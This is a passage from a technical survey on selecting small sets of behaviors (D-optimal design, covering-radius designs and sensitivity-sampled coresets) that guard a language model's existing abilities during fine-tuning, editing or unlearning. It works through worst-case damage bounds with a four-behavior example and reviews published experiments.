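The second fact also gives an algorithm called Frank–Wolfe. It starts with any weights whose behaviors together reach every direction. At each step, it finds the behavior with the largest bᵀG⁻¹b and shifts some weight to it from all the others, repeating until g is close enough to d. The best share to shift is (g − d)/(d(g − 1)). If A and B start with equal weights, the first step moves 49.9 percent of the weight to C, and g drops from 362 to 2.21. Further steps add weight to A and C, so B's share shrinks toward zero.

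Lattimore and colleagues cite a method that finds a near-optimal design for a pool of k behaviors, each with d features, in roughly kd² operations. For a million behaviors with 100 features each, that is ten billion operations, which an ordinary computer can finish quickly. Computing the features usually takes far more computation, because the algorithm needs a feature vector for every behavior in the pool and the model has to process each behavior to produce one.

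A greedy method adds whole behaviors one at a time, choosing whichever raises the log-determinant most. If V is the sum of the tables a aᵀ for the behaviors already chosen, plus a small starting matrix, then adding b raises log det V by log(1 + bᵀV⁻¹b). The greedy method therefore also picks the behavior with the largest bᵀV⁻¹b, which is the one the current set measures worst. It produces a set of a definite size, but the equivalence theorem applies to adjustable weights, so it does not guarantee that a greedy set minimizes g.

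A developer can also minimize the worst case directly. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimal Design for Adaptive In-Context Prompt Tuning in Large Language Models* to choose worked examples for a prompt. At each step they add the example that most reduces the largest bᵀG⁻¹b over a separate list of test questions. The same rule could choose easily obtained reference inputs that protect a different list of important behaviors. But choosing 600 inputs from 10,000 to protect 10,000 behaviors with 100 features would take hundreds of trillions of operations, compared with about a hundred million for the near-optimal design.

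### How far an unlisted behavior can move

In practice, damage will not be exactly linear in the features. Let e be the largest gap between the actual damage on any member of the pool and ⟨a, u⟩, and let t be the tolerance on the behaviors in the support. Then |⟨a, u⟩| is at most e + t on every support point, and so

uᵀGu = Σ ρ(a)⟨a, u⟩² ≤ (e + t)².

For any behavior b in the pool, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

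|⟨b, u⟩| ≤ √(bᵀG⁻¹b) · √(uᵀGu) ≤ (e + t)√g.

The actual damage on b can differ from ⟨b, u⟩ by at most e, so it is at most

e + (e + t)√g.

An optimal design has g = d but may need thousands of points. Lattimore and colleagues show that about 4d log log d + 16 points are enough for a design with g of at most 2d, however large the pool is. The table gives the number of points and the resulting upper bound on damage for a tolerance of t = 0.01.

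| Features (d) | Points needed | Ceiling if e = 0 | Ceiling if e = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 50 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 100 | about 630 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | about 7,750 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

If damage means the rise in an answer's loss, a tolerance of 0.01 lets a listed answer's probability fall by about 1 percent. With 100 features, an unlisted answer's probability could fall by 13 percent if damage is exactly linear and by 25 percent if e = 0.01.

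More features usually describe damage more accurately, but they weaken the guarantee. If going from 100 features to 1,000 cuts e from 0.01 to 0.001, the ceiling still rises from 0.29 to 0.49, because the larger square root outweighs the better fit. A developer does better with a few features that predict damage well than with many that describe the behavior in detail.

The bound comes from a result by Lattimore and colleagues about bandits, in which a learner chooses among many actions with unknown rewards and can try only some of them. They proved that a least-squares estimate from the points of a near-optimal design is within e + (e + β)√(2d) of the reward of every action, where β is an upper limit on the measurement error. Their paper does not discuss preservation sets, but the inequality does not depend on what the numbers measure, so replacing rewards with damage and measurement error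 with tolerance gives the preservation bound.

The least-squares estimate can also help when a listed behavior has exceeded its tolerance. If an intervention raises A by 0.01 and lowers C by 0.03, the estimated change in D is 0.7 × (0.01 − 0.03) = −0.014, and calculating it doesn't require testing D. The estimate is exact if damage is exactly linear. Otherwise, its error is at most e(1 + √g).

The proof also needs only a limit on the weighted average of squared damage, since uᵀGu equals that average when e = 0. A single average can therefore limit the worst case, if the developer weights it by ρ and squares each change so that improvements can't offset losses. An unweighted average over a hand-picked set gives a much looser limit if the set covers some directions thinly. With equal weights on A and B, for example, C could move by 19 times the tolerance for the same average.

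### When one behavior breaks alone

No method of choosing the set can remove the square-root factor in every case. Lattimore and colleagues, building on earlier work by Du and others, show this with nearly orthogonal feature vectors. If d is at least 8 log(k)/c², there are k unit vectors in d dimensions with no two having an inner product above c in absolute value. For a million behaviors and c = 0.1, about 11,050 features are enough.

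Let u be 0.1 times the feature vector of one of those behaviors. That behavior changes by 0.1, while each of the other 999,999 changes by at most 0.01. A developer could list all 999,999, hold each to a tolerance of 0.01 and still miss damage ten times as large to the one left out. Damage is exactly linear in this example, so the failure comes only from the tolerance and the geometry of the pool.

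If damage is not exactly linear, one behavior can move without any of the others moving. With 1,000 features and e = 0.01, there is a pool of about a million behaviors in which any one can move by 0.03 while the rest stay at exactly zero. A developer would have to test about 530,000 behaviors on average to find the one that moved. Even if none of the listed behaviors moves, a near-optimal design with 7,750 points can guarantee only that no behavior moves by more than 0.46.

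Such pools are easy to construct, since vectors drawn at random from a high-dimensional sphere have a reasonable chance of being nearly orthogonal. But a model's behaviors are not random, and many share skills such as arithmetic or grammar. Lattimore and colleagues define a ratio λ, specific to a pool and a set, that can replace √g in the damage bound. It is the largest movement anywhere in the pool divided by the largest movement inside the set, in the worst case over all u. In the four-behavior pool, λ is 19 for the set of A and B and 1.4 for the set of A and C. A developer can compute λ by solving one linear program for each member of the pool, and it may be much smaller than √(2d).

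Assuming that the intervention acts through only a few features also avoids the factor. Dong and Yang (2023), in *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?*, show that if only s of the d features matter, a learner can estimate every reward to within a constant multiple of e. The number of tests grows with (1/e)ˢ times the number of ways to choose s features from d. With 100 features, two of which matter, and e = 0.01, that is about 50 million tests, ignoring constants. Testing every behavior in a pool of a million would take fewer. Accepting an error that grows with √s reduces the number to roughly ten thousand. Their algorithm for the smaller error chooses each test based on earlier results, so it could guide an audit after the intervention but could not select a fixed preservation set beforehand.

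The factor √g appears only in going from the average squared damage to the damage to a single behavior. If the behaviors that users need come from the same distribution as the listed ones, the average squared damage is uᵀGu for both, apart from sampling error and the misfit e. In the example with a million behaviors, the one that moves by 0.1 adds only 0.00000001 to this average. Lattimore and colleagues give the corresponding result for ordinary prediction, where the average squared error from n random examples is of the order d/n + e², with no factor of d on the e² term.

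A random sample of typical use may therefore be good enough for a developer who cares only about average performance, but it does little to protect rare behaviors. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models trained by reinforcement learning on a single new domain. The score on CountBenchQA, a test of counting objects in images, fell by up to 67 percent, while the average across all benchmarks barely changed because scores on science and reasoning rose in the same runs.

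### Do language models meet the assumptions?

The bound applies to the target of the intervention, like everything else in the pool. With 100 features, t = 0.01 and exactly linear damage, the target's loss could change by at most 0.14. But raising a new answer's probability from 0.1 percent to 90 percent lowers its loss by 6.8. If an edit does that while the whole support stays within tolerance, either the target's feature vector is much larger than the set can control or the target's change is not linear in the features. The second explanation is plausible with compressed features, because a few hundred numbers cannot describe every direction in which billions of weights can move. Any unlisted behavior that depends on the missing directions is also unprotected. A developer can check the bound by computing it for the target before the intervention and comparing it with the change the intervention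 achieves.

A linear model of the loss also becomes less accurate as the weights move. Kumar and colleagues derived how far the weights can move before a quadratic approximation of the change in a model's outputs stops being accurate. In real reinforcement learning runs, the weights moved beyond that distance within about 120 steps. This figure does not apply directly to a linear model of the loss, because the approximation was for changes in output probabilities, but it suggests that features computed once, before a long run, will describe only its early part. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that their reference gradients protected factual accuracy only when the gradients were repeatedly recomputed.

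The bound magnifies errors of this kind because it multiplies e by 1 + √g, which is about 15 for 100 features and a near-optimal design. Even if the listed behaviors do not change, the bound keeps every other behavior within 0.1 only if the features predict damage to within 0.0066.

A version of the bound also holds for the KL divergence and similar measures, which grow with the square of a small weight change. Kumar and colleagues divide the curvature of the loss on an unlisted capability by the curvature of the loss on the reference inputs. Their transfer coefficient κ is the largest value of this ratio over the directions in which training moves the weights. If the loss on the reference inputs is ε, drift on the capability is at most κε, to second order. When each behavior has a single feature vector and training can move the weights in every direction, κ equals bᵀG⁻¹b, so D-optimal design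 minimizes the largest κ in the pool.

If training moves the weights in a direction that affects a capability but none of the reference inputs, κ is infinite. But the reference inputs don't need to cover directions that training never uses. Standard design theory covers all directions in the feature space equally, so it may use listed behaviors to guard against changes that the intervention would never make. Mukherjee and colleagues point to a related weakness in their greedy rule, which chooses examples without using the labels observed so far. This is harmless in a linear model, but they consider it undesirable in a language model. A preservation set chosen only from features has the same drawback, because it doesn't depend on what the intervention does.

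The features themselves may also miss the damage. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) studied 502 models, retraining without particular examples so that they knew exactly what each model had not seen. They then tried to detect each missing example from the model's responses. For 7.8 percent of the examples in one analysis, they succeeded only when they looked beyond the 36 dimensions that the model's final classification layer used. In one of these cases, the signal lay about five standard deviations from the average in a direction outside those 36. They could not detect some deletions in any space they tried. They were looking for traces of deletion rather than damage, but a design built from the 36-dimensional features could not have responded to changes outside those dimensions.

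Telling more deletions apart provably takes more features. If a linear score must respond to its own deletion at least ten times as strongly as to any other, distinguishing 1,000 deletions takes at least 91 features. The same mathematics applies to behaviors, where being able to identify them conflicts with protecting them. If a linear score responds strongly to one behavior and weakly to all others, using it as the vector u gives an intervention that breaks that behavior and barely moves the rest. So when the features let a developer identify exactly which behavior has changed, listed behaviors in the pool give one another little protection.

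The last assumption is that the pool contains the behavior. A behavior outside the pool can still be protected if its feature vector b satisfies bᵀG⁻¹b ≤ g and its damage fits the linear model equally well. These vectors fill an ellipsoid, which for an optimal design is the smallest one centered at zero that contains the whole pool, with the support on its boundary. With A and C as the support, a behavior at (0.6, −0.6) could move by at most 0.012 even though it resembles nothing in the pool. But a behavior that depended on a third feature, which no member of the pool used, could move by any amount. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about curated reference inputs, for which κ is infinite outside the directions their pool covers, however many inputs the developer adds. For example, a pool of exam questions might contain none whose features respond to a change in tone.

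D-optimal design tends to select extreme examples because the support lies on the boundary. Corrupted text or a mislabeled question can have an unusually long gradient and enter the set for that reason alone. Scaling all gradients to the same length would prevent this, but it would discard information about which behaviors are most sensitive to a change in the weights.

### Experiments with log-determinants

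Researchers have used the log-determinant mainly to choose examples for a model to learn from. *FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025) selects a small part of a dataset for fine-tuning, with the aim of losing little quality. It treats the model's last layer as a set of logistic regressions, one for each token in the vocabulary, whose inputs are the embeddings just before that layer. With 1,000 features and 100,000 tokens, the full information matrix would have about 100 million rows, which is far too large, so the method maximizes a lower bound that needs only a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix. At each step, it adds the sentence whose tokens raise the log-determinant most. The gain from adding any sentence can only shrink as the set grows, so the algorithm can skip recalculating most of the gains.

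In a synthetic test with 20 tokens and 10 features, FisherSFT needed 1,000 sentences to match the worst-case prediction error that the best competing method reached with 2,000. Deb and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 on sentences chosen from 10,000 lines of Shakespeare and used GPT-4o to judge which of two models wrote more fluent Shakespeare. GPT-4o picked FisherSFT's output over that of a model trained on random sentences in 80 percent of comparisons with 100 training sentences, 56 percent with 200, and 74 percent with 5,000. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so 56 percent is hard to distinguish from a tie. The synthetic result is more relevant to preservation because it measured the worst case and its data came from the kind of model the theory assumes. Neither experiment tested whether the model kept its earlier abilities.

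Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did measure forgetting in *Fisher-Guided Submodular Data Selection for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*. They used a log-determinant to choose medical text for further training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then measured the average drop in its scores on five general tests. Their main method uses the Fisher information to weight each text's gradient in two ways, one emphasizing directions to which the original model's outputs are sensitive and the other directions to which they are not. The table shows how changes to the selection rule affected the results, in percentage points.

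| How the medical text was chosen | Gain on medical tests | Average drop on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2 | 3.5 |
| Log-determinant, unweighted gradients | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Log-determinant, Fisher-weighted gradients | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| Largest gradients in sensitive directions, no log-determinant | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Selecting texts with the log-determinant led to five times as much forgetting with unweighted gradients as with weighted ones, so the choice of features mattered. The last row suggests that the determinant did little for preservation. Taking the texts with the largest gradients in sensitive directions kept forgetting almost as low, and the difference of 0.2 points is smaller than the uncertainty on the individual tests. The model did clearly learn more medicine with the determinant. The selected texts were also training material, so the experiment does not show how well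 a determinant would choose behaviors to hold fixed.

The nearest thing to a D-optimal preservation set is in Zhang, Wu and Du (2026), in *NADS*. They first fine-tune a copy of the model on the new task with no protection at all. For each text in a synthetic pool, they measure the KL divergence between the original model and this copy, giving less weight to places where the original was uncertain. This drift score, uᵢ, shows which behaviors the intervention is likely to change. They then look for the K texts that maximize

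Σ uᵢ + β log det(I + Σ zᵢzᵢᵀ),

where zᵢ is a feature vector made from the model's last hidden layer and β sets the importance of variety. Finally, they fine-tune the original model on the new task while training it to match its old outputs on the chosen texts.

The drift score addresses a weakness of pure D-optimal design by directing the set toward behaviors that the planned intervention changes. But NADS saves time by keeping only the diagonal entries of the matrix when it computes the determinant, which loses some information about variety. For example, two copies of a text at (0.7, 0.7) get the same variety score as one text at (0.7, 0.7) and another at (0.7, −0.7), although the first pair covers only one direction and the second covers two perpendicular ones. Zhang and colleagues report a better balance between new-task performance and general ability than other methods, across three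 model families with 3 to 9 billion parameters. That result comes from using the drift score, the variety term and the matching of old outputs together, so it can't be credited to the determinant.

No published experiment appears to compare a D-optimal preservation set with a random one of the same size on behaviors outside both. *GRACE* (2026) uses gradients to select retain sets for unlearning, but with clustering and a matching procedure instead of a determinant. Cho and colleagues ran the kind of comparison a direct test would need, though without a D-optimal set. They chose two of four task types for replay before a medical update, then measured what share of the model's correct answers on four other tasks survived.

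In a 4-billion-parameter model, 92.9 percent of the correct answers survived when two of the four task types were chosen at random, 93.4 percent when the model chose them from descriptions of the types alone, and 95.7 percent when it also received information about the intervention, a medical task. A D-optimal set resembles the second case because it depends on the pool and not on the intervention. Using the descriptions alone improved on random choice by only half a point, and adding information about the intervention gained more than two points further. In models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, informed selection was no better than random. Combining two partial collections of tasks raised the surviving share at all three sizes, by 3 to 4.4 points over the better collection alone. Breadth was therefore more reliable than selection, although choosing two types out of four leaves little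 room for any selection method to show an advantage.

Kumar and colleagues' results give another reason to doubt the value of careful selection. They compared reference inputs made of uniformly random tokens with real examples covering five kinds of ability, spread out to keep the covering radius small. The real examples protected the model better when the set was small, but random tokens matched or beat them once the set reached a modest size. In theory, reference inputs that constrain all directions equally give the best worst-case protection, and the content of real examples can improve on random inputs by only a limited factor. However, their analysis shows that content is necessary for protecting capabilities close to the new training domain. A developer who expects damage near the target therefore still has a reason to choose examples from that area, even if random text protects the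 rest of the model equally well.

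## What does spreading the examples evenly protect?

The D-optimal guarantee weakens quickly when damage isn't close to linear in the features. Suppose an intervention disturbs polite explanations of sums (D in the four-behavior pool) but leaves plain arithmetic (A) and polite tone (C) alone. Because A and C don't change, a linear model predicts that D doesn't either. Space-filling design, which spreads the chosen points evenly over the region of interest, relies on the weaker assumption that behaviors with similar feature vectors suffer similar damage.

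### Covering radius and smallest gap

Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker set out the two main criteria in 1990, and statisticians use them to choose inputs for computer simulations that are too slow to run many times. Write S for the chosen set and ‖b − s‖ for the distance between two feature vectors. A minimax design minimizes the covering radius,

r = max min ‖b − s‖,

where the minimum runs over the chosen points s and the maximum over every behavior b in the pool. It is the distance from the worst-placed candidate to its nearest chosen point. A maximin design instead maximizes the smallest gap between any two chosen points. As John, Johnson and colleagues, in *Minimax Distance Designs In 2-Level Factorial-Experiments*, point out, the minimax criterion presumes no underlying model, whereas D-optimality does.

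To place two points on a line from 0 to 1, a maximin design puts them at the ends, which leaves the middle 0.5 away from both. A minimax design puts them at 0.25 and 0.75, so nothing on the line is more than 0.25 from the nearest point. Pronzato (2017), in *Minimax and maximin space-filling designs*, notes that maximin designs push points toward the boundary of the region much more than minimax designs do, and that this difference grows with the number of dimensions.

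The table applies both criteria to the four-behavior pool with room for two.

| Chosen pair | Smallest gap | Covering radius |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.14 | 1.27 |
| A and C | 1.41 | 0.76 |
| A and D | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| B and C | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| B and D | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| C and D | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Minimax picks B and C, because B is slightly closer to D than A is and only 0.14 from A. Maximin picks A and C, the same pair as D-optimality. Pronzato explains the connection through a model in which responses at nearby points are correlated. When that correlation fades very quickly with distance, a maximin design maximizes the determinant of the correlation matrix, and a minimax design minimizes the largest prediction variance. Those two aims coincide in linear regression, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, but here they lead to different sets.

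Choosing examples from the ends of a range makes sense if damage varies linearly across the range, because preserving behavior at both ends also preserves everything between them. If damage varies smoothly but not linearly, behavior in the middle can change while the ends stay the same, and a central example protects more of the nearby behaviors than one at either end.

Latin hypercubes, which McKay, Beckman and Conover (1979) introduced, are another common space-filling design. They divide the range of each input variable into as many equal intervals as there are points and put exactly one point in each interval. This works for a simulation whose temperature and pressure an engineer can set separately. It doesn't suit text, because nobody can write a prompt that has a chosen value in each of several thousand embedding coordinates, and most combinations of values probably don't correspond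 to any prompt.

### A guarantee from smoothness

Suppose that damage changes by at most L per unit of distance, and that each chosen behavior moves by at most t. Take any behavior b in the pool and let s be its nearest chosen point. The damage to s is at most t, and the damage to b differs from it by at most L‖b − s‖. Since that distance is at most r, the damage to b is at most

t + L · r.

With t = 0.01 and L = 0.1, choosing B and C gives a ceiling of 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.63 = 0.073. Choosing A and C gives 0.086, and choosing A and B gives 0.137. A developer can also replace r with each behavior's own distance, which shows, for example, that A can move by at most 0.024 if the set is B and C.

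A tighter tolerance helps surprisingly little. Even if B and C don't move at all, the ceiling falls only from 0.073 to 0.063, because the rest of it comes from distance. If the damage is exactly linear, however, the D-optimal ceiling is proportional to the tolerance t. For the set of A and C with a tolerance of 0.01, it limits the change in D to 0.014, about a sixth of what the smoothness bound allows. The smoothness bound is looser because it accounts for the possibility that a polite explanation breaks on its own.

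The smoothness bound extends to behaviors outside the pool. If a new behavior lies at distance q from its nearest pool member, it can move by at most t + L(r + q), provided that L still holds there. A developer can compute q for any prompt users send, and so can see when the bound is too weak to be useful.

L is hard to determine. If the features are full loss gradients and the weight change is small, L is at most the length of the weight change, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Embeddings have no such formula. A trial intervention gives only a lower limit, because some pair that the developer didn't measure may differ more sharply. For example, if A rises by 0.01 while B falls by 0.01, L is at least 0.02/0.14, or about 0.14.

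### Choosing the farthest point

Finding the set with the smallest covering radius is computationally hard, even for points on a plane. *Clustering to Minimize the Maximum Intercluster Distance* (Gonzalez, 1985) gives a simple method that finds a set whose radius is at most twice the smallest possible. The method starts from any candidate, then repeatedly adds the candidate farthest from everything chosen so far.

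If we start from A in the four-behavior pool, we add C because it is the farthest candidate, and the resulting radius of 0.76 is 1.2 times the optimum. If we start from B, we also add C, and B and C happen to be the best pair.

Suppose the method has chosen k points and the farthest remaining candidate is at distance h. Every chosen point was at least h from all earlier choices when the method added it, so the k chosen points and the remaining candidate are k + 1 points that all lie at least h apart. For any set of k centers, two of these k + 1 points must share a nearest center. By the triangle inequality, their distances to that center add up to at least h, so one of them is at least h/2 away. Therefore, no set of k points can have a radius below h/2.

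Gonzalez used a slightly different objective, the largest distance between two members of the same cluster, and Pronzato gives the version for covering radius. Gonzalez also proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor for his objective unless P = NP, which would mean that a large class of apparently hard problems has fast solutions.

A developer can also use the proof to decide when to stop searching. If farthest-point selection leaves a radius of 0.8 with 1,000 examples, every set of 1,000 from that pool has a radius of at least 0.4, and getting below 0.4 requires more examples or different features. The method computes the distance between each chosen point and each candidate, so choosing 1,000 examples from a million takes about a billion distance calculations. Selection can also start from behaviors the developer has already decided to include.

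The factor of two depends on the triangle inequality, which the usual cosine dissimilarity (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) can violate. *Whispering Wisely* (2026), which selects speech recordings for fine-tuning, uses this dissimilarity and claims no guarantee for it. However, *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* (Equilbey, 2026) notes that √(2(1 − cos)) is a true distance and that the farthest-point method picks the same points with either measure. The factor of two therefore holds for this distance. The dissimilarity is proportional to the square of the distance, so its factor is four.

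### From labeling images to fine-tuning language models

Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, applied the covering radius to neural networks to choose which images people should label so that a classifier trained on those images would work on the rest. Their theorem bounds the gap between the average loss on the whole pool and on the labeled images by a multiple of the covering radius, plus a sampling term. It assumes that the loss and the class probabilities change smoothly with distance, and that the trained model has zero loss on the labeled images. In preservation sets also, an added example lowers the bound only if it reduces the covering radius.

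They measured the distance between images using the activations of the network's final fully connected layer, and improved on the farthest-point solution with an exact solver that could leave one image in 10,000 uncovered. On two sets of small photographs and one of house numbers, their method beat random selection and every other method they tried.

Equilbey's 2026 study tested the explanation behind those results. It used small pools, including 2,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, and labeled at most 148 images. On MNIST, farthest-point selection left the average image farther from its nearest labeled example than random selection did, because it used its labels on isolated images. It was also less accurate than random selection under the four distances computed without labels, but more accurate when a small network relearned its features at each cycle. K-medoids, which minimizes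 the mean distance instead of the largest, beat random selection on the image pools in every setting. Sener and Savarese had found a similar method ineffective and blamed its neglect of unusual images. They used deep networks and far more labels, so both findings may be right for their own conditions.

These experiments measured average accuracy, so mean distance is the natural quantity to use. It also suits average damage, which over the pool is at most t plus L times the mean distance. The experiments don't count against the covering radius as a limit on the worst case, but they do show a drawback of trying to reduce it. Farthest-point selection, like D-optimal design, would list scraps of corrupted text early. Leaving a few candidates uncovered avoids this, but some of them could be rare behaviors that matter.

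In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested a method for language models that is closer to covering the pool on average. They clustered fine-tuning examples by the model's own last-layer representation and drew one example at random from each cluster. On three multiple-choice datasets, each with a single kind of task, this did about as well as random selection. On 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many domains, the results were better but uneven. With 5 percent of the data, clustered selection scored 62.6 on MMLU against 61.2 for random selection, but 31.8 on HumanEval against 36.5. With 25 percent, it scored higher on both.

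Pandia and colleagues also found that models trained on subsets whose distribution over clusters was closer to the full data's tended to have higher accuracy, with absolute rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. However, they calculated these correlations across subsets of different sizes. A larger subset usually matches the full data better and also trains a better model, so size could account for part of the correlation. They measured success by accuracy on tasks, not by damage to the model's existing abilities.

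Evidence on damage is more limited and less favorable. In the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, random tokens eventually protected a model as well as real examples chosen for a small covering radius. A result from the unlearning method RA² also fits poorly with the idea that a smaller radius means more protection. Ling and colleagues trained with 500 retained passages and with smaller sets drawn from them, down to 25. Each smaller set was contained in the larger ones, so its covering radius was at least as large under any distance measure. Accuracy on ordinary questions that followed a hazardous one was 51.8 percent with 25 passages and 41.8 percent with 500. However, each run showed the model the same total number of passages, so it saw each of the 25 far more often. The smaller sets may also have weakened the unlearning, which would have left less damage to prevent.

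### How many points it takes

If the feature vectors fill a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions and each chosen example covers a ball of radius r, then each example covers at most a fraction rᵈ of the volume, so covering everything takes at least (1/r)ᵈ examples. The table compares this minimum with the size of a near-optimal D-optimal design.

| Features (d) | Minimum for r = 0.5 | Minimum for r = 0.1 | Near-optimal D-optimal design |
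|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | about 25 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion | about 50 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 10²⁰ | about 100 |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 630 |

The values in the D-optimal column grow slowly because a linear model has only d unknown numbers. A function known only to be smooth can rise or fall separately in every small region, so each region needs its own example. Pronzato limits his review to about ten dimensions and concludes that minimax and maximin designs based on ordinary distance "do not seem relevant for large d".

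A real pool is finite, so covering a million behaviors never takes more than a million examples. If the behaviors form tight clusters or vary in only a few ways, a small set may cover them well, even when each vector has thousands of entries. The developer can check this by computing the radius, which is easy for a finite pool.

Without such structure, adding examples barely helps. In the earlier example of a million unit vectors, no two have an inner product above 0.1 in absolute value, so any two are between 1.34 and 1.48 apart. Listing one vector gives a covering radius of at most 1.48, and listing all but one still leaves a radius of at least 1.34, so the ceiling hardly moves until the list is complete. This warning is accurate because an intervention can damage any one of those behaviors far more than the rest.

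Compressing the features to ten numbers would shrink the radius without reducing the risk. Two behaviors that differed only in the discarded information would then have the same feature vector, and if only one of them broke, no finite L could account for the difference in damage.

### Does distance in an embedding track damage?

An edit can damage behaviors together even when their embeddings are far apart. For example, unlearning one person's birth date may disturb answers to other questions of the same form. The guarantee still holds in this case, but the selection method wastes examples by covering related behaviors as separate regions.

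The opposite case is more dangerous. An embedding made for searching across languages puts a question and its French translation close together, but further training can damage a model's French much more than its English. If the set contains only the English question, the French one looks protected because it is nearby. Variety of prompts can also differ from variety of tasks. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) makes this distinction and classes farthest-point methods with those that rely mainly on the variety of prompts in an embedding space.

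The choice of distance is therefore part of the guarantee, and Equilbey recommends treating it that way. Multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change the guarantee, because L becomes ten times smaller. Switching to another embedding can change L, the radius and the chosen set at once, so a smaller radius in one embedding than in another isn't evidence of better protection.

### The boundary between refusing and answering

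Some interventions are supposed to change behavior sharply between similar requests. Suppose safety training raises the probability of refusal from 0 to 1 for a request about killing a person, and leaves it at 0 for one about killing a computer process. If the two requests are 0.05 apart in the embedding, the change per unit of distance is 20, so L must be at least 20 even when the intervention works perfectly. To guarantee that every change in refusal probability stays below 0.1 with t = 0.01, the covering radius would have to be under 0.0045. With a radius of 0.05, the upper bound is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't change by more than 1.

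Removing harmful requests from the pool doesn't solve the problem, because safety training often makes a model refuse some harmless requests too, which creates a similar boundary among them. An unlearned model can have equally abrupt boundaries, such as the one between "Challenger" and "challenger" in Peleg and colleagues' test.

Equilbey's analysis of image classes shows how demanding such boundaries are. To apply it to damage, suppose that every behavior either breaks completely, which counts as 1, or doesn't change at all. Let Δ be the smallest distance between a broken behavior and an intact one. L is then at least 1/Δ, so even if no listed behavior changes, the ceiling can fall below 1 only if r is smaller than Δ. In that case, each behavior is broken or intact just as its nearest listed one is, so the guarantee covers every behavior. If r is Δ or larger, the ceiling is at least 1 and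 rules out no damage.

In Equilbey's MNIST pool, farthest-point selection had to take 88 to 93 percent of the images, depending on the distance measure, to get the radius below Δ, the smallest distance between images of two different digits. On a second set of digits, it had to take 54 percent. The selection method accounts for part of this, since the proven minimum for any selection was between 9 and 41 percent on MNIST and 3 percent on the second set. The share needed for a refusal boundary could be larger or smaller, since prompts differ from digits. But adding examples to a pool can never increase Δ, and tests of over-refusal deliberately add harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones.

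A single L for the whole pool makes the ceiling needlessly high for behaviors far from any boundary. The proof works one behavior at a time, so a developer could use a small L where damage varies slowly and a large one near a boundary, then place examples more densely there. Equilbey cites a related 2022 method by Li and Rudzicz that keeps the farthest-point rule but scales its distances by the model's uncertainty. For refusals, that would favor requests that the model sometimes answers and sometimes declines. However, uncertainty before the intervention shows where the old boundary lies, and safety training may move the boundary into requests that the model used to answer consistently.

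## What does a coreset preserve, and what can it miss?

D-optimal and space-filling designs try to limit the damage to each behavior separately, and their bounds weaken as the number of features grows. A coreset, more modestly, is a small weighted set of behaviors whose total damage stays close to the total over the whole candidate pool, so we can estimate the pool's average damage by measuring damage on the set.

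### A guarantee about totals

Let f(b) be the damage that an intervention does to behavior b. Each intervention gives a different function f, and the functions that a developer wants to guard against form a class. A set with weights w(s) is a coreset for that class if

|Σ w(s) f(s) − Σ f(b)| ≤ ε · Σ f(b)

for every f in the class, where s runs over the set and b over the pool. Bachem, Lucic and Krause (2017), in *Practical Coreset Constructions for Machine Learning*, call this a strong coreset. A weak coreset has to be accurate only for the best solution. If ε is 0.1 and the weighted set implies an average damage of 0.001, the true average is between 0.0009 and 0.0011.

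The guarantee requires a measure of damage that is never negative, such as squared change or KL divergence. Change in loss doesn't qualify, because it is negative when a behavior improves.

The words "for every f" matter when the developer trains on the set. If 500 randomly drawn behaviors serve as a penalty, training can produce a weight change that spares those 500 and harms others, even if the sample would have accurately estimated the loss for an intervention fixed in advance. A strong coreset is accurate for any intervention in its class, including the one training produces. Bachem and colleagues prove that minimizing a loss on a coreset gives a solution whose loss on the full pool is at most 1 + 3ε times the lowest possible, if ε is below one third. The result still holds if the developer adds the target's loss, provided that this loss is non-negative and computed in full.

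### Sampling by sensitivity

A random sample can badly misestimate damage that is concentrated in a few behaviors. If an intervention damages one behavior out of 1,000, a random sample of 100 misses it 90 percent of the time and shows no damage. When the sample includes it, the estimate is ten times too high, because each sampled behavior stands for ten.

Sensitivity sampling draws behaviors more often if they could account for a large share of the damage. Langberg and Schulman introduced the idea in 2010, and Feldman and Langberg (2011), in *A Unified Framework for Approximating and Clustering Data*, extended it to a general method. The sensitivity of a behavior is its largest possible share of the total:

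σ(b) = max f(b) / Σ f(b′),

with the maximum over all f in the class and the sum over the pool. Add up the sensitivities to get the total sensitivity S. The developer draws m behaviors, each time choosing b with probability q(b) = σ(b)/S, and gives each one drawn the weight 1/(m · q(b)). The weights correct for the uneven sampling, so the estimate is right on average.

Suppose damage is ⟨a, u⟩², the square of the linear change used in D-optimal design. The sensitivity of a is then aᵀM⁻¹a, where M = Σ a aᵀ over the whole pool. Statisticians call this the leverage score of a. If the pool spans all d feature dimensions, the scores sum to d. *Determinantal Point Processes for Coresets* (2018) shows that sensitivity and leverage differ in ordinary regression, because the error also depends on a recorded answer. The table gives the scores for the four-behavior pool of arithmetic (A and B), a polite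 tone (C) and a polite explanation of a sum (D).

| Behavior | Sensitivity | Chance per draw | Weight if two are drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.48 | 24% | 2.08 |
| B = (0.9, 0.1) | 0.36 | 18% | 2.75 |
| C = (0, 1) | 0.74 | 37% | 1.35 |
| D = (0.7, 0.7) | 0.42 | 21% | 2.41 |

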